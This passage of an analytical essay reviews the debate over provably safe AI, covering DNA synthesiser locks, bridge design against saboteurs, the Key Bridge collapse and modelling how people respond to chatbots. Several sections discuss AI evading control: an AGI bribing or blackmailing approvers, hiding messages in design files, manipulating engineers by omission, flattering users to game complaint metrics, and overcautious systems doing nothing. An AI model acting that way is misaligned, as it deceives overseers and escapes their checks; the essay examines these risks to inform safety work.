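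But unlike an automatic predictor, the signers can ask who wants the sequence and what for, visit the laboratory, or wait for more evidence. Omohundro points out that laboratories handling dangerous organisms already have committees that must sign off on experiments that might lead to harm. He wants at least that level of control for synthesisers on the open market. A signature could come from a regulatory committee or from a secure government database of sequences that experts consider safe.

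An AGI might also persuade, bribe or blackmail the signers. Tegmark and Omohundro raise this risk when discussing nuclear weapons, and warn against giving a small group too much power. The same warning applies to a committee that can authorise any sequence. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest adding *provable meta-contracts*, which are rules for changing the first set of rules. One might require a vote before a new signer gets a key. Such rules prevent one corrupt official from acting alone, but a plausible false application could deceive the whole committee.

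### Whether Dickson attacked the wrong proposal

One commenter accused Dickson of attacking a stronger proposal than anyone had made. He agreed that simulating every cell in a human body would show whether a sequence was safe, but wrote that the proposal was to check narrower questions about whether someone was using a synthesiser to make something harmful. He pointed to a passage in which Dalrymple and colleagues list some easier tasks that would be useful in the near term, including a synthesiser that provably can't make *certain* pathogens.

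A third guarantee falls between the other two. The machine compares each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and the proof shows that it never makes anything that matches.

| Guarantee | What the proof has to model | Who or what judges harm |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence's risk of harmful use is below a bound | Molecules, bodies and users | The world model |
| The machine makes no listed pathogen | The machine and the test for a match | The people who write the list |
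| The machine makes nothing without a signature | The machine and its keys | The people who sign |

The charge is only partly right. Dickson quoted the example of the bioengineering agent accurately, and the example does require a bound on the risk of harmful use. Tegmark and Omohundro used even stronger language in their 2023 paper, writing that AI systems for biochemical design would not synthesise anything unless it was "provably safe for humans", and that DNA synthesisers would not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds directed his remark about a thousand years of microbiology at that paper, and the paper's wording gives him grounds for it.

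Dickson, however, introduced the idea of simulating 36 trillion cells himself, because he could see no other way to make a precise prediction. He also left out the easier tasks, which his argument about biology doesn't affect. In the discussion, Omohundro said that judging which DNA sequences are safe was not among the "low hanging fruit" he and Tegmark were proposing, though such methods might help with it some day. That position is sensible, but much more modest than the one in their paper.

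### Whether this is the machine in the proof

Dickson's fifth challenge applies to the lock as well. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proofs will let rival companies and countries check each other's systems with very little trust. But even if a synthesiser comes with a flawless proof about its design, the buyer still has to know that the machine was built to that design, with no manufacturing defects or backdoors.

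Dickson doubts that an inspector could ever establish this completely. It would mean taking the machine apart down to its smallest components and comparing them with detailed plans, and giving inspectors those plans would create security risks. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems will always need intensive and continuous inspection. People who use an AI system over the internet can't inspect it at all, and they can't tell whether the proof they received describes the system that answers them.

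Omohundro outlined an answer while discussing the machinery of a ship. Each component would carry trustworthy records of who made it, where it had been and what maintenance it had received. For a synthesiser, the factory could sign a record for each chip, the assembler could sign one for the finished machine, and the tamper sensors would protect the machine from then on. A buyer could also send the chip a random number, which it would return with a signature only that chip can produce.

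This would make many kinds of fraud much harder, and it would let a buyer detect a swapped chip without opening the case. But a signature on a record only proves that someone with the right key signed it. If a factory worker signs for a part he never tested, the record is authentic but false. The chip's reply to the random number also shows only that the right chip is present, and someone may have wired the pumps to a different one. Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors with provably valid readings, but those sensors would need trustworthy records too, so at some point a person has to inspect the physical device.

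The inspection can be modest. If inspectors take apart 300 machines chosen at random from a large batch and all of them match the design, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the batch differ from it. Because of the tamper sensors, they would not then have to repeat the inspection every week. This is less work than the continuous inspection Dickson expects, but much more than reading a proof. A random sample would also probably miss a single machine that someone had altered for a particular customer.

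The proponents' comparison with nuclear treaties also supports Dickson here. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that countries could ratify these treaties partly because each side could verify that the others weren't diverting their nuclear activities to military use. The countries verified this largely by sending inspectors to the facilities.

### Screening rules by late 2026

Real screening relies on lists and human judgement. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a synthesis company compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. Many large companies do this voluntarily, but not all do.

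The US government first issued screening guidance in 2010 as a voluntary best practice. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), it revised the guidance in 2023, and an executive order then made screening a condition of federal funding. The resulting framework appeared in April 2024. ASPR, the federal health emergency agency, describes it in *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* as requiring laboratories that take federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from approved sources. In May 2025, a new executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

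The 2024 framework came closest to the proponents' ideas in its provisions for benchtop machines. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, manufacturers were to build in screening as a required step before synthesis, "in a verifiable manner". That resembles the guarantee based on a list of forbidden sequences, although the framework didn't call for a formal proof.

The framework also asked companies to try to screen for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they don't come from a regulated organism. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported on 2 October that the federal standard was due to change on 13 October to require companies to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, as well as those that resemble something on a government list. The government had promised to publish guidance before that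 date on how to apply the standard, but had not yet done so.

This change moves screening partway from checking a list to predicting harm. It doesn't go as far as the 2024 example, because a rule about *known* functions depends on published experiments rather than a simulation. Companies still need someone to decide which functions count and how strong the evidence must be, and nobody could formally prove that a machine follows the rule until the rule had been written down exactly.

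The rules also left out many buyers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls the executive branch's new system for federally funded science workable, but says that Congress still has to cover everyone else. In June 2026, researchers, technologists and former White House officials had asked for mandatory screening in an open letter, published in GEN as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. ChinaTalk lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its supporters, and describes bipartisan bills in the Senate and the House.

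American law can't directly bind companies elsewhere, and about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are Chinese, according to ChinaTalk. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins expects that foreign companies may adopt screening without a treaty if the United States makes it a condition of selling there. She also recommends building on NIST's tests of what screening systems can detect. Such tests would measure how often a system catches the sequences it should, which a proof about the machine can't establish.

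## Bridges: design rules under accident and under attack

Engineers understand bridges far better than biologists understand unfamiliar genes, so bridges should suit the proponents better than DNA does. In the discussion under Dickson's post, Omohundro used bridges to answer Dickson's claim that guarantees about the physical world will only ever be rough approximations that hold for short periods. He pointed out that engineers already design bridges from models with known limits, and that the bridges stand for a long time. Engineering handbooks contain equations for each component and tables of measured values, such as how much repeated loading a bearing can take. Omohundro expects AI systems to translate this knowledge into the language of proof assistants, programs such as Lean that check every step of a formal proof. An AI system could then deliver a bridge design and a proof that the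 design follows the handbook rules.

### What the certificate would cover

Take a steel girder that rests on a support at each end and carries an even load. The greatest bending stress, at the middle, is

stress = wL² / 8Z,

where w is the load per metre, L is the span, and Z measures how well the girder's shape resists bending. With a load of 30 kilonewtons per metre, a span of 20 m and a Z of 0.01 m³, the stress is 150 megapascals (MPa). If the design rules allow 200 MPa, the girder passes.

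If the load could be 10% higher or lower, the stress lies between 135 and 165 MPa, and the girder still passes. Omohundro favours software that carries upper and lower limits like these through every step of a calculation and accounts for rounding errors, so that the final range must contain the equation's true answer. He blames failures and deaths on the American habit of asking a specialist whether a program seems numerically stable.

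He also values the certificate because anyone can check a formal proof, whereas clients now have to trust an expert who may be incompetent or corrupt. The extra work may be modest, since formal proofs tend to be only 4 to 10 times as long as the informal arguments they replace.

The certificate doesn't show that the mill supplied steel of the right grade, or that the 200 MPa limit is low enough. Someone also has to translate the rules correctly. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a later LessWrong post, broadly agrees that formal verification is an obvious use for AI but disputes the common assumption that formal work is free of slop.

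### Did theory make bridges safer?

Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges as historical evidence. They write that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that deeper theoretical understanding later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

The second figure is sound. It comes from a 2014 dissertation by Wesley Cook, who estimated that between 87 and 222 American bridges collapse each year. The country has about 600,000 bridges, so the upper estimate means that 0.37% collapse per decade. Cook's central estimate of 128 a year means about 0.2%.

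The first figure, which they credit to the historian David McCullough, is much less reliable. The United States had no national inventory of bridges until after the Silver Bridge collapsed in 1967, so any percentage for the 1870s is a rough estimate. McCullough's figure also describes new bridges, whose design faults may show up early, while Cook's covers bridges of all ages. Still, even if the true figure for the 1870s was only 5%, bridges have become more than ten times safer.

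Theory was only part of the reason bridges became safer. Steel replaced wood and cast iron over the same period, and governments introduced regular inspections and weight limits for lorries. The record therefore supports using models together with testing and upkeep, though it covers only bridges whose designers wanted them to stand.

### A designer who wants the bridge to fall

Another commenter thought that Omohundro had misjudged what a proof of compliance would achieve. The rules usually produce a sound bridge when a well-meaning engineer follows them. But if the commenter secretly wanted to make a bridge collapse while following modern design principles, he didn't think he would "have any problems in doing so". He would look for ways a bridge could satisfy the rules and still be unsafe. He also doubted that the existing principles are precise enough for anyone to prove that a design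 follows them.

Suppose that 1,000,000 designs comply with the rules and that 10 of them have a fatal flaw. An engineer who picks a compliant design without regard to the flaws gets a bad one with probability 10/1,000,000, or 0.00001. A saboteur who can recognise the flaws examines k designs at random and builds a flawed one if he finds it. His chance of success is about

1 − (1 − k/1,000,000)^10,

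because he fails only if all 10 flawed designs are among those he hasn't examined.

| Compliant designs examined | Chance of finding a flawed one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 |

The rules and the designs are the same in every row. An average failure rate depends on how often people choose each design:

average = sum over all designs of (chance of choosing the design × chance that it fails).

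Engineers measure this average over the designs they usually choose. A saboteur chooses differently, so they can tell little from it about what he will build. They need a limit on the *largest* chance of failure among compliant designs to guard against him, and here that chance is 1. The (1 − ε)^n bound has the same weakness if engineers estimate ε from ordinary use.

An average does give some protection if the search is limited. If no design is more than K times as likely to be chosen as before, the average failure rate can rise by at most a factor of K. With K = 100, the chance of a bad bridge is at most 0.001. This is why Ammann's idea of limiting how much information an AI system's choice can carry would help. If the system can only pick from 1,024 designs that someone else drew at random, its choice carries at most 10 bits, and the risk is at most about 1%. That might be tolerable for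 a city building one bridge, but not for a system that makes thousands of such choices.

A designer can also find a flaw without meaning to. The engineers' first plan for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State called for a stiff deck with trusses 25 feet deep. Leon Moisseiff, a leading bridge engineer, replaced them with girders 8 feet deep, which were cheaper and more elegant. His calculations covered the steady push of the wind but not how wind could twist a light, flexible deck back and forth. The bridge opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 40 miles per hour. Moisseiff's pursuit of a slender bridge had led him to a design that the theory of the day described badly. An AI system told to use as little steel as possible would also push its designs toward the limit of what the rules allow.

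### Proof against a class of adversaries

Omohundro replied that he had brought up present-day engineering only to answer Dickson, and agreed that today's practices probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries. To guard against them, he wants a proof that covers every action a specified class of adversary could take.

He mentions *branch and bound*, a method that divides the possible actions into regions and eliminates each region once a calculation shows that everything in it is safe. Suppose that an adversary may park one lorry weighing up to 400 kilonewtons (about 40 tonnes) anywhere on a 20 m girder. For a lorry x metres from one end, treated as a single point, the greatest bending moment is

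400 × x × (20 − x) / 20 kilonewton-metres.

Suppose the girder can take 2,100. Testing a thousand parking places would leave gaps between them, so the verifier checks whole stretches. For a stretch from a to b, it replaces x with its largest value, b, and 20 − x with its largest value, 20 − a, which gives an upper limit for the whole stretch. For the entire girder this limit is 8,000, which is too high to show that the girder is safe. The verifier therefore splits the girder in two, gets a limit of 4,000 for each half, and splits again. From 0 to 5 m the limit is 2,000, so that stretch needs no further splitting. Near the middle, the verifier needs pieces half a metre long, for which the limit never exceeds 2,100. Forty pieces of that length cover all of the infinitely many places where the lorry could stand.

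This does answer the commenter's point for this adversary. The argument doesn't depend on the average. No parking place is dangerous, so he can't find one that is, however cleverly he searches.

But the proof covers one lorry. Two lorries parked nose to tail could overload the girder, and so could one that weighs 500 kilonewtons. The adversary could also cut through the steel. Engineers can widen the class of attacks to include two lorries, or ten, by using a heavier girder. They can't include every possible attack, since enough explosive will destroy any girder. Someone has to decide which attacks to include, and a clever adversary will start by looking for one just outside that class.

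Omohundro's own example from computing shows how an attacker can find a case outside a class that seemed complete. Programmers treat a memory chip as a grid of ones and zeros that changes only when a program writes to it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads some memory cells so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring cells, which can help an attacker extract cryptographic keys. A proof covering every sequence of ordinary reads and writes would have missed this, because it would have assumed that reading a cell does not change its neighbours. Omohundro says attackers are defeating the fixes people have designed so far. He proposes modelling the electrical effect itself, finding every pattern of access that triggers it, and having AI systems rewrite programs to avoid those patterns.

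That would probably be a better defence than another improvised fix, but it would still come after researchers had discovered the attack. Omohundro accepts that the accuracy a model needs depends on the adversary. Weak models often suffice against ordinary people, while a powerful AI system would search for the model's faults. The same discussion contains a long dispute over whether fundamental physics is complete enough to support such proofs, but neither Rowhammer nor the Tacoma Narrows collapse required new physics.

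### The collapse of the Key Bridge

On 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power as it left Baltimore and drifted into a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six members of a road crew, and the wreckage blocked the port for 11 weeks. Early estimates put the cost of a replacement at $1.7 billion, but in November 2025 Maryland raised its estimate to between $4.3 billion and $5.2 billion.

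That summer, Omohundro cited the collapse as an example of flawed safety engineering that guaranteed protections could prevent. The bridge had opened in 1977 over one of the country's busiest shipping routes, and he asked whether its designers could have foreseen that a ship might hit it. He also asked whether an attacker could black out other ships in the same way.

One commenter thought this case was particularly hard for provable safety. A proof would be impossible if engineers modelled the ship's power supply with basic physics, but trivial if they used a circuit diagram, because power sources on circuit diagrams never fail. No level of detail in between is obviously correct. He thought engineers could at most prove that a modelled power supply withstands a list of modelled threats.

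The same commenter broke safe shipping into five steps: engineers design a safe ship, managers approve it without cutting essential features, shipwrights build it to the design, the operator follows the manuals, and nothing unforeseen happens during the ship's life. All five have to go right for some 60,000 ships. He thought a provably safe design would help mainly with the first step, where he believed failures were rare.

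Some arithmetic supports him. If each step goes right for 99.9% of ships, independently of the others, something goes wrong on about 300 of the 60,000. Perfect design would reduce that to about 240. Omohundro agreed that management today is open to corruption and malpractice. He expects robots to do much of the physical work in future, with formal rules governing each machine from raw materials to maintenance. For now, he said, engineers can't prevent physical failures, but they can bound how often failures happen and limit the damage.

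### What investigators found on the ship

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) announced in November 2025 that a badly placed label had stopped a signal wire from going fully into its terminal. The loose connection opened a circuit breaker, and the ship lost power. The crew restored it, but a second blackout followed because they had been using a flushing pump to supply fuel to the generators, and this pump didn't restart by itself after the first blackout. The pilots tried to change course, but the ship was already too close to the bridge.

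A model could have exposed the danger without including the label, which no designer would have put in one. Engineers could have used nondeterminism, allowing any single wire to come loose at any moment without specifying why or how often. A verifier would then have searched for a wire whose failure could leave the ship without propulsion and steering. This partly answers the commenter who saw no correct level of detail, because engineers can leave out the causes of a failure if they include its effects. The approach has limits, though, because no ship will pass verification if the model lets any number of wires fail at once.

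The pump is a harder case because a model based on the ship's drawings would have assumed that the crew used the intended fuel pumps, which restart automatically. Only someone who knew how the crew ran the engine room could have corrected that assumption. A runtime monitor could have compared the pumps in use with those in the model and raised an alarm before the ship sailed.

Formal work on vehicles often relies on assumptions that exclude accidents like this one. When researchers verified part of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft, they assumed that the aircraft would respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. A proof about the *Dali* under the same assumptions would have applied only while the ship could still steer.

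### The calculation nobody had done

The bridge itself needed no such detailed model. AASHTO, the association of American state transport officials, published a method in 1991 for estimating how often a ship will bring a bridge down. In simplified form, it multiplies five numbers:

collapses per year = N × A × G × C × F

- N is the number of ships that pass each year
- A is the chance that a passing ship goes off course
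- G is the chance that a ship off course hits a pier
- C is the chance that the hit causes a collapse
- F is the share of the danger that remains after any protection around the piers.

Suppose that 2,000 large ships pass each year, 6 in 100,000 go off course, 5% of those would hit a pier, half of the hits would cause a collapse, and the piers have no protection. The result is

2,000 × 0.00006 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.003,

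or one collapse in about 330 years. For the most important bridges, AASHTO's limit is one in 10,000 years. This imaginary bridge is 30 times over the limit, and its owner would need barriers that removed 29/30 of the danger.

The Key Bridge was in much the same position. In March 2025, the NTSB reported that the bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had never made this calculation, although AASHTO had long recommended it for existing bridges. When investigators made it themselves from recent traffic, they found a risk almost 30 times the limit. That is nearly a 3% chance of collapse per decade from ships alone, at least seven times the rate from all causes for American bridges overall. The NTSB named 68 other bridges, in 19 states, whose owners didn't know whether they were over the limit.

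A quantified model would therefore have exposed the bridge's weakness years earlier. It didn't need a formal proof, and it didn't need to predict a loose wire or anything else about the *Dali*, because the off-course rate covers all causes together. Dickson could reasonably count this as a success for the rough estimates he accepts. Omohundro could reply that the estimate was only recommended, and that if the law had required a certificate, somebody would have noticed it was missing.

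The calculation also has to be updated as ship traffic changes. In 1980, the ship *Blue Nagoya* lost propulsion and hit the Key Bridge, causing only minor damage. The *Dali* was about ten times its size. A risk model based on the ships of 1980 would have been reasonable then but badly wrong by 2024.

Any model of ships and piers would have left out some of what happened that night. The pilots' warning gave the police time to stop traffic from entering the bridge, but nobody warned the road crew in time. The NTSB listed the lack of a quick way to reach the crew among the causes of the deaths.

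AASHTO's method is also a calculation about accidents. Its rate of 6 ships off course per 100,000 passages doesn't apply to an attacker who takes control of a ship and steers it at a pier. For the passage he chooses, both A and G are close to 1, and the chance of collapse for the imaginary bridge rises from about 1 in 700,000 to 1 in 2. Barriers that remove 29/30 of the danger on average might not help, because he could pick a ship too heavy for them. The owner would need protection that stops every ship able to reach the pier. Unlike most limits on an adversary, this one can have a physical basis. If engineers surround the pier with a wide enough bank of rock and sand, then whoever is steering, a ship with a deep hull runs aground before reaching it.

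## Systems that deal with people: modelling human behaviour

A chatbot that answers questions about medicines, money or politics takes no physical action itself, so whether an answer does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. A world model that bounds the harm therefore has to describe people. A physical barrier can make this unnecessary, as when a wide enough bank of rock stops a ship whatever its captain wants, but there is rarely such a barrier between an AI adviser's answer and the harm it could do.

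### Whose mind to model

Dickson thinks misinformation looks even harder to model than dangerous DNA. Developers who want to know whether a chatbot's answer could misinform someone can't tell in advance where the answer will go. The user might post it on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developers don't know which parts of the world, or even whose mind, to model.

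They would also struggle to define misinformation. Dickson points out that a real photograph can be extremely misleading out of context, and asks whether it should count as misinformation or as fact. True sentences can mislead in the same way. An adviser could list three genuine side effects of a vaccine and leave out that each affects one person in a million. A verifier that checked every sentence against a medical database would pass the answer, even though it would give many readers a false belief.

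Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this, and one of their examples is a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. A robust version of that rule needs a very detailed world model, because advice can turn out badly for many reasons. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then they need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, since people disagree about whether some outcomes harm anyone. A substitute that is easier to measure may stop tracking harm once an AI system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a chatbot optimised to reduce complaints could do so by flattering the people it misleads.

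The 2024 paper also grades specifications, on a scale from 0 to 7. A rule in ordinary language that another AI system interprets is at level 2. A hand-written formal rule for one limited property, such as a safe following distance, is at level 3. A level 7 specification would encode everything people might want in every context. A formal version of "Never give harmful advice" that worked for every user would be a long way up this scale, although the rule sounds modest.

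The paper's example of a medical diagnosis agent also shows how easily a world model can leave out human behaviour. The agent recommends treatments, and its world model covers the human body and environmental causes of disease, but not what patients do with the recommendations. A patient who takes double the dose, or stops as soon as he feels better, can be harmed even if the advice was correct according to the model.

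### Letting people do anything

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model people with nondeterminism. For each person, the model contains a set of possible behaviours, some of which may involve chance, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. Modellers do not have to estimate how likely each behaviour is, so the model needs no theory of psychology, and an auditor can still read it.

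The usefulness of the result depends on how much the set contains. For example, an adviser might have to recommend a daily dose of a medicine that is dangerous above 4 g a day and does nothing below 1.5 g. The dose must be safe for every patient in the model.

| What patients in the model may take | Highest dose the adviser can recommend |
|---|---|
| Up to the recommended dose | 4 g |
| Up to twice the recommended dose | 2 g |
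| Up to four times the recommended dose | 1 g |
| Any amount | None |

The second row is a good compromise because it covers a common mistake and still leaves a dose that works. In the third row, the adviser can only recommend a dose that does nothing. In the last row, the best available bound on the probability of harm is 1, which guarantees nothing.

That bound would be 1 even if the adviser never spoke, because a patient who could do anything could swallow the whole packet unprompted. Counting only the harm that the adviser *causes*, by comparing what happens with what would have happened without it, doesn't solve the problem, because a patient who could do anything could also swallow the packet only if the adviser says good morning. To get a useful bound, the modeller has to assume limits on how people respond to words.

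The rule for following distance also depends on a limit on human behaviour, since it assumes that the driver in front won't brake harder than 8 m/s². Engineers can defend that figure by measuring brakes and tyres, whatever the driver is thinking. Nobody has a comparable measurement of how much a sentence can influence a reader.

### A limit on harm per conversation

The modeller could simply assume a limit. Say that the chance of harm is at most 0.0001 per conversation, whatever the user is like. Then for a million conversations,

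expected harms ≤ 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100.

The bound follows from the assumption, and it may be useful to a regulator deciding whether 100 expected harms are acceptable. But the proof is one multiplication, so the bound is only as reliable as the assumed 0.0001. It also allows for at least one harm being certain. The harms may come all together, because a chatbot can give the same bad answer to everyone who asks the same question. For example, a 1% chance of 10,000 harms also gives an expected 100.

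Testing could support the figure in principle. By the arithmetic used for the robot arm, about 30,000 conversations without harm would give 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000. Showing with the same confidence that the expected harm is below one per million conversations would take about 3 million. But while an engineer can see at once whether an arm has strayed, harm from a chatbot's advice may appear months later, in someone who never used it. Developers would have to follow up each conversation for a long time, and they might still miss the people who were harmed.

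The rate also depends on both the people and the chatbot. If a new version is more persuasive, records of how people responded to the old one no longer show the limits of how they will respond to the new one. For the same reason, a model based on how people respond to human advisers would be unsafe for an AI system that might influence them more strongly. The modeller would have to allow for responses that nobody has yet observed, which brings the model back towards one in which people can do anything.

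A runtime monitor helps less here than it does in a car. It can read the conversation, but it can't observe what the user does afterwards. If it detects a problem, its fallback is to stop the chatbot, which doesn't undo advice that someone has already taken or passed on. Ammann's cautious backup controller also needs a safe state to return to. For a car, that can mean stopping, but the equivalent for a person who has come to believe something false is much less clear.

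### Strong models of machines, weak models of people

A guarantee that depends on both a rigorous model of the machinery and a weaker model of its social effects can be no more reliable than the weaker model. Combining the two works much better when the machinery limits what can happen, however people respond.

A bank's AI assistant might be allowed to move at most £200 a day out of an account unless a member of staff phones the customer. If the software enforces the limit and counts every way the assistant can move money, nobody loses more than £200 a day through the assistant alone. For 10,000 customers the bound is £2 million a day, which is a lot of money but still a meaningful limit. The bound requires no assumption about psychology, because the model used in the proof can let the customer be careless, frightened or a fraudster.

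The proof limits what persuasion can achieve through one channel. The assistant could still talk a customer into visiting a branch and withdrawing everything, which the proof would not cover. For political misinformation, there may be no single channel to limit.

Large numbers of people can be easier to model than one person. Ammann considers guaranteed-safe AI a poor fit for problems that depend on individuals' actions, unless something like the law of large numbers smooths those actions out. Suppose each of a million homes independently has a 10% chance of drawing a kilowatt of electricity at a given moment. The expected demand is 100 megawatts, and actual demand will almost always be within 2 megawatts of that. A grid operator can rely on this without knowing why any particular household uses electricity.

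Crowds are predictable only when people act independently, and an AI system that advises everyone can destroy that independence. If an app tells every home that power is cheap right now, demand could rise to 1,000 megawatts. The operator could design for that worst case, since a home's wiring limits how much power it can draw, but may not be able to rely on differences between homes averaging out.

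### Whether to let the AI talk to people at all

Ammann sees guaranteed-safe AI as a way to contain very capable systems that may no longer be safe for people to deal with directly, partly because they might be able to model and exploit human psychology. Such a system could propose a schedule for a power grid, for example, which the verifier would check before anyone used it, but it would not chat with people. She limits the approach to systems that could not discover and exploit new physical principles purely by computation.

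A commenter under her post, who described himself as generally a fan of formal verification, gave psychology as a good example of something he strongly expected the approach not to handle. He asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or write a specification that forbids an AI system from exploiting it. He saw two alternatives. One was not to build such systems, and he wanted the proponents to say so openly if they meant that. The other was to use them only for tasks where a verifier can prove that an answer is correct and unique, and he wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work that covers.

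Ammann's position is close to the second of these. She argues that many narrow applications built the same way could add up to wide coverage, but she gives no figure for the share of valuable work they could cover. The commenter's request is reasonable, because that share largely determines how much pressure developers will feel to let people use the systems directly.

Her position avoids the need to over-approximate a mind as long as the containment holds. But people still read the schedule and write the specification, so human minds are still involved.

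### Influence through useful work

The discussion under the announcement of the 2024 paper focused on this point. A critic proposed mental influence as a test case for the whole idea. He asked for a specification that "would allow me to radically change my ideas, but not to be driven insane", and doubted that anyone could find one. He thought an approach based on formal boundaries between people and their surroundings was achievable but plainly insufficient, since good and bad influences cross the same boundary. He expected an adequate specification to be about as hard to find as a full solution to the problem of giving AI the right values.

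A defender of the approach largely agreed about chatbots. He thought that until someone solves that larger problem, highly capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals in the world that people had agreed in advance. On this view, a general-purpose chatbot that capable can't be safe yet. He thought very large economic growth was possible without one, because people could use such systems for narrow tasks with agreed specifications.

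The defender himself also pointed out that a malicious system could hide harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design that provably meets its specification. If a design file is 10 megabytes long and 1% of it could vary without affecting the proof, the system has 800,000 bits in which to hide a message, enough for 100,000 characters of text. He hoped to close this channel with training that favours designs with short descriptions and penalises a system that keeps choosing particular designs when others are equally simple. He expected this to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and wanted to fund an experiment by the end of 2025 to test it.

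The critic paraphrased the offer as a promise that a malicious superintelligence could only manipulate people indirectly, and said this was not the assurance he wanted "from something calling itself 'Guaranteed safe'". He noted that a system can manipulate people by leaving information out. This defeats a penalty on complexity, because an omission makes the output shorter. Even if the penalty did block hidden messages, he saw no assurance against other routes to harm. He thought the experiment was probably a good idea, but that its label should make a humbler claim, such as that nobody had yet found a way in which the system was unsafe.

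He seems right about the label. A proof that a solar farm's design meets its electrical specification covers only the farm's electrical behaviour. If the specification doesn't mention the engineers' minds, the design file can manipulate the engineers even when the proof is flawless. And if the protection against that is a training method supported by experiments, it rests on the kind of evidence that the proponents consider too weak elsewhere.

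The two also discussed the opposite failure, in which a system that has to satisfy many cautious specifications at once does nothing, or locks the world into whichever path looks least harmful. The critic expected this, and the defender agreed that doing nothing was the most likely way for the approach to fail. But he thought some valuable tasks would avoid this problem, such as installing solar panels with robots that don't hurt animals or irreversibly affect existing structures, and that talk to people only from a highly structured script. Apart from what its timing conveys, a robot choosing from 16 fixed sentences can convey at most 4 bits each time it speaks, which leaves very little room for manipulation or advice.

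### Young's argument from information theory

In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) argues that nobody can specify harm completely if what counts as harm is settled outside the specification. The argument uses *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

Let O be whether a case is really harmful and S the specification's verdict on it. The *mutual information* between them is the amount by which knowing the verdict reduces the uncertainty about the truth:

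I(O; S) = H(O) − H(O | S),

where H(O) is the uncertainty beforehand and H(O | S) is what remains afterwards. A second paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), states the premises briefly. Harm is external to the specification, and it is ambiguous or depends on context, so H(O) > 0. Young concludes that I(O; S) < H(O), which means that some uncertainty always remains, however good the algorithm and however plentiful the data.

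Young derives this from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. That theorem alone gives only I(O; S) ≤ H(O), and the two sides are equal whenever the verdict determines O. For example, whether a robot arm's tip is inside a marked zone is a fact outside the specification, and it varies from case to case, so its entropy is above zero. Yet a rule about distance can capture it exactly. Young therefore also needs the premise that some uncertainty about harm remains whatever the specification takes into account. This premise is very close to the conclusion, though it is plausible for many ethical questions. If people who know every relevant fact still split 90 to 10 over whether a case is harmful, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain about what a randomly chosen one of them will say.

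Even if we grant the premise, the result doesn't apply to probabilistic specifications. A bound on the probability of harm can hold even if nobody can classify every case, just as a forecast of a 30% chance of rain can be correct while the weather remains uncertain.

A cautious specification can be perfectly safe and still miss much of the information about which answers are harmful. Suppose that of 100 equally common kinds of answer, 60 are clearly harmless, 10 are clearly harmful and 30 are disputed, with half of the disputed ones in fact harmful. A specification that allows only the 60 never lets a harmful answer through. Its verdicts remove about 0.43 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is harmful, or 53%. Young proposes this ratio, I(O; S)/H(O), as a measure of how well an AI system is aligned. But a specification that allowed every harmful answer and blocked every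 harmless one would score 100%, because reversing its verdicts would classify every answer correctly.

The argument does support an estimate of how much harmless behaviour caution would rule out. The specification in this example also blocks 15 harmless kinds of answer, and it would block more if people disagreed more. Young suggests large studies of how often people disagree about ethical cases, which would help to show how big the disputed region is. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such disagreement by letting a system use several specifications at once, so a verifier could require a low risk of harm under each definition. As disagreement widens, this approach comes closer to the paralysis the critic predicted.

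*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) bears more directly on whether a specification is good enough. It proves that a reward function, which scores outcomes for an AI system to maximise, must carry at least a certain amount of information about people's true values if the system's performance by those values is to stay above a safety threshold. However, the theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so a designer who learns how bad one outcome is learns nothing about any other. Human values have much more structure than that. For example, someone who knows that poisoning one child is terrible also knows that poisoning another would be.

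The theorem is also about maximising a score, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues require a safety specification that the system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. The specification should therefore need less detail, though a planner that pursues some other goal can still search for gaps in it.

Young proposes adding hardware that limits an AI system's speed, force and reach whatever its software does, much as a circuit breaker cuts the power when the current gets too high. Like the bank's daily limit, this has the advantage of not needing a definition of harm that covers every case. It suits robots much better than chatbots, whose effects don't depend on force.

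### Who decides what to specify

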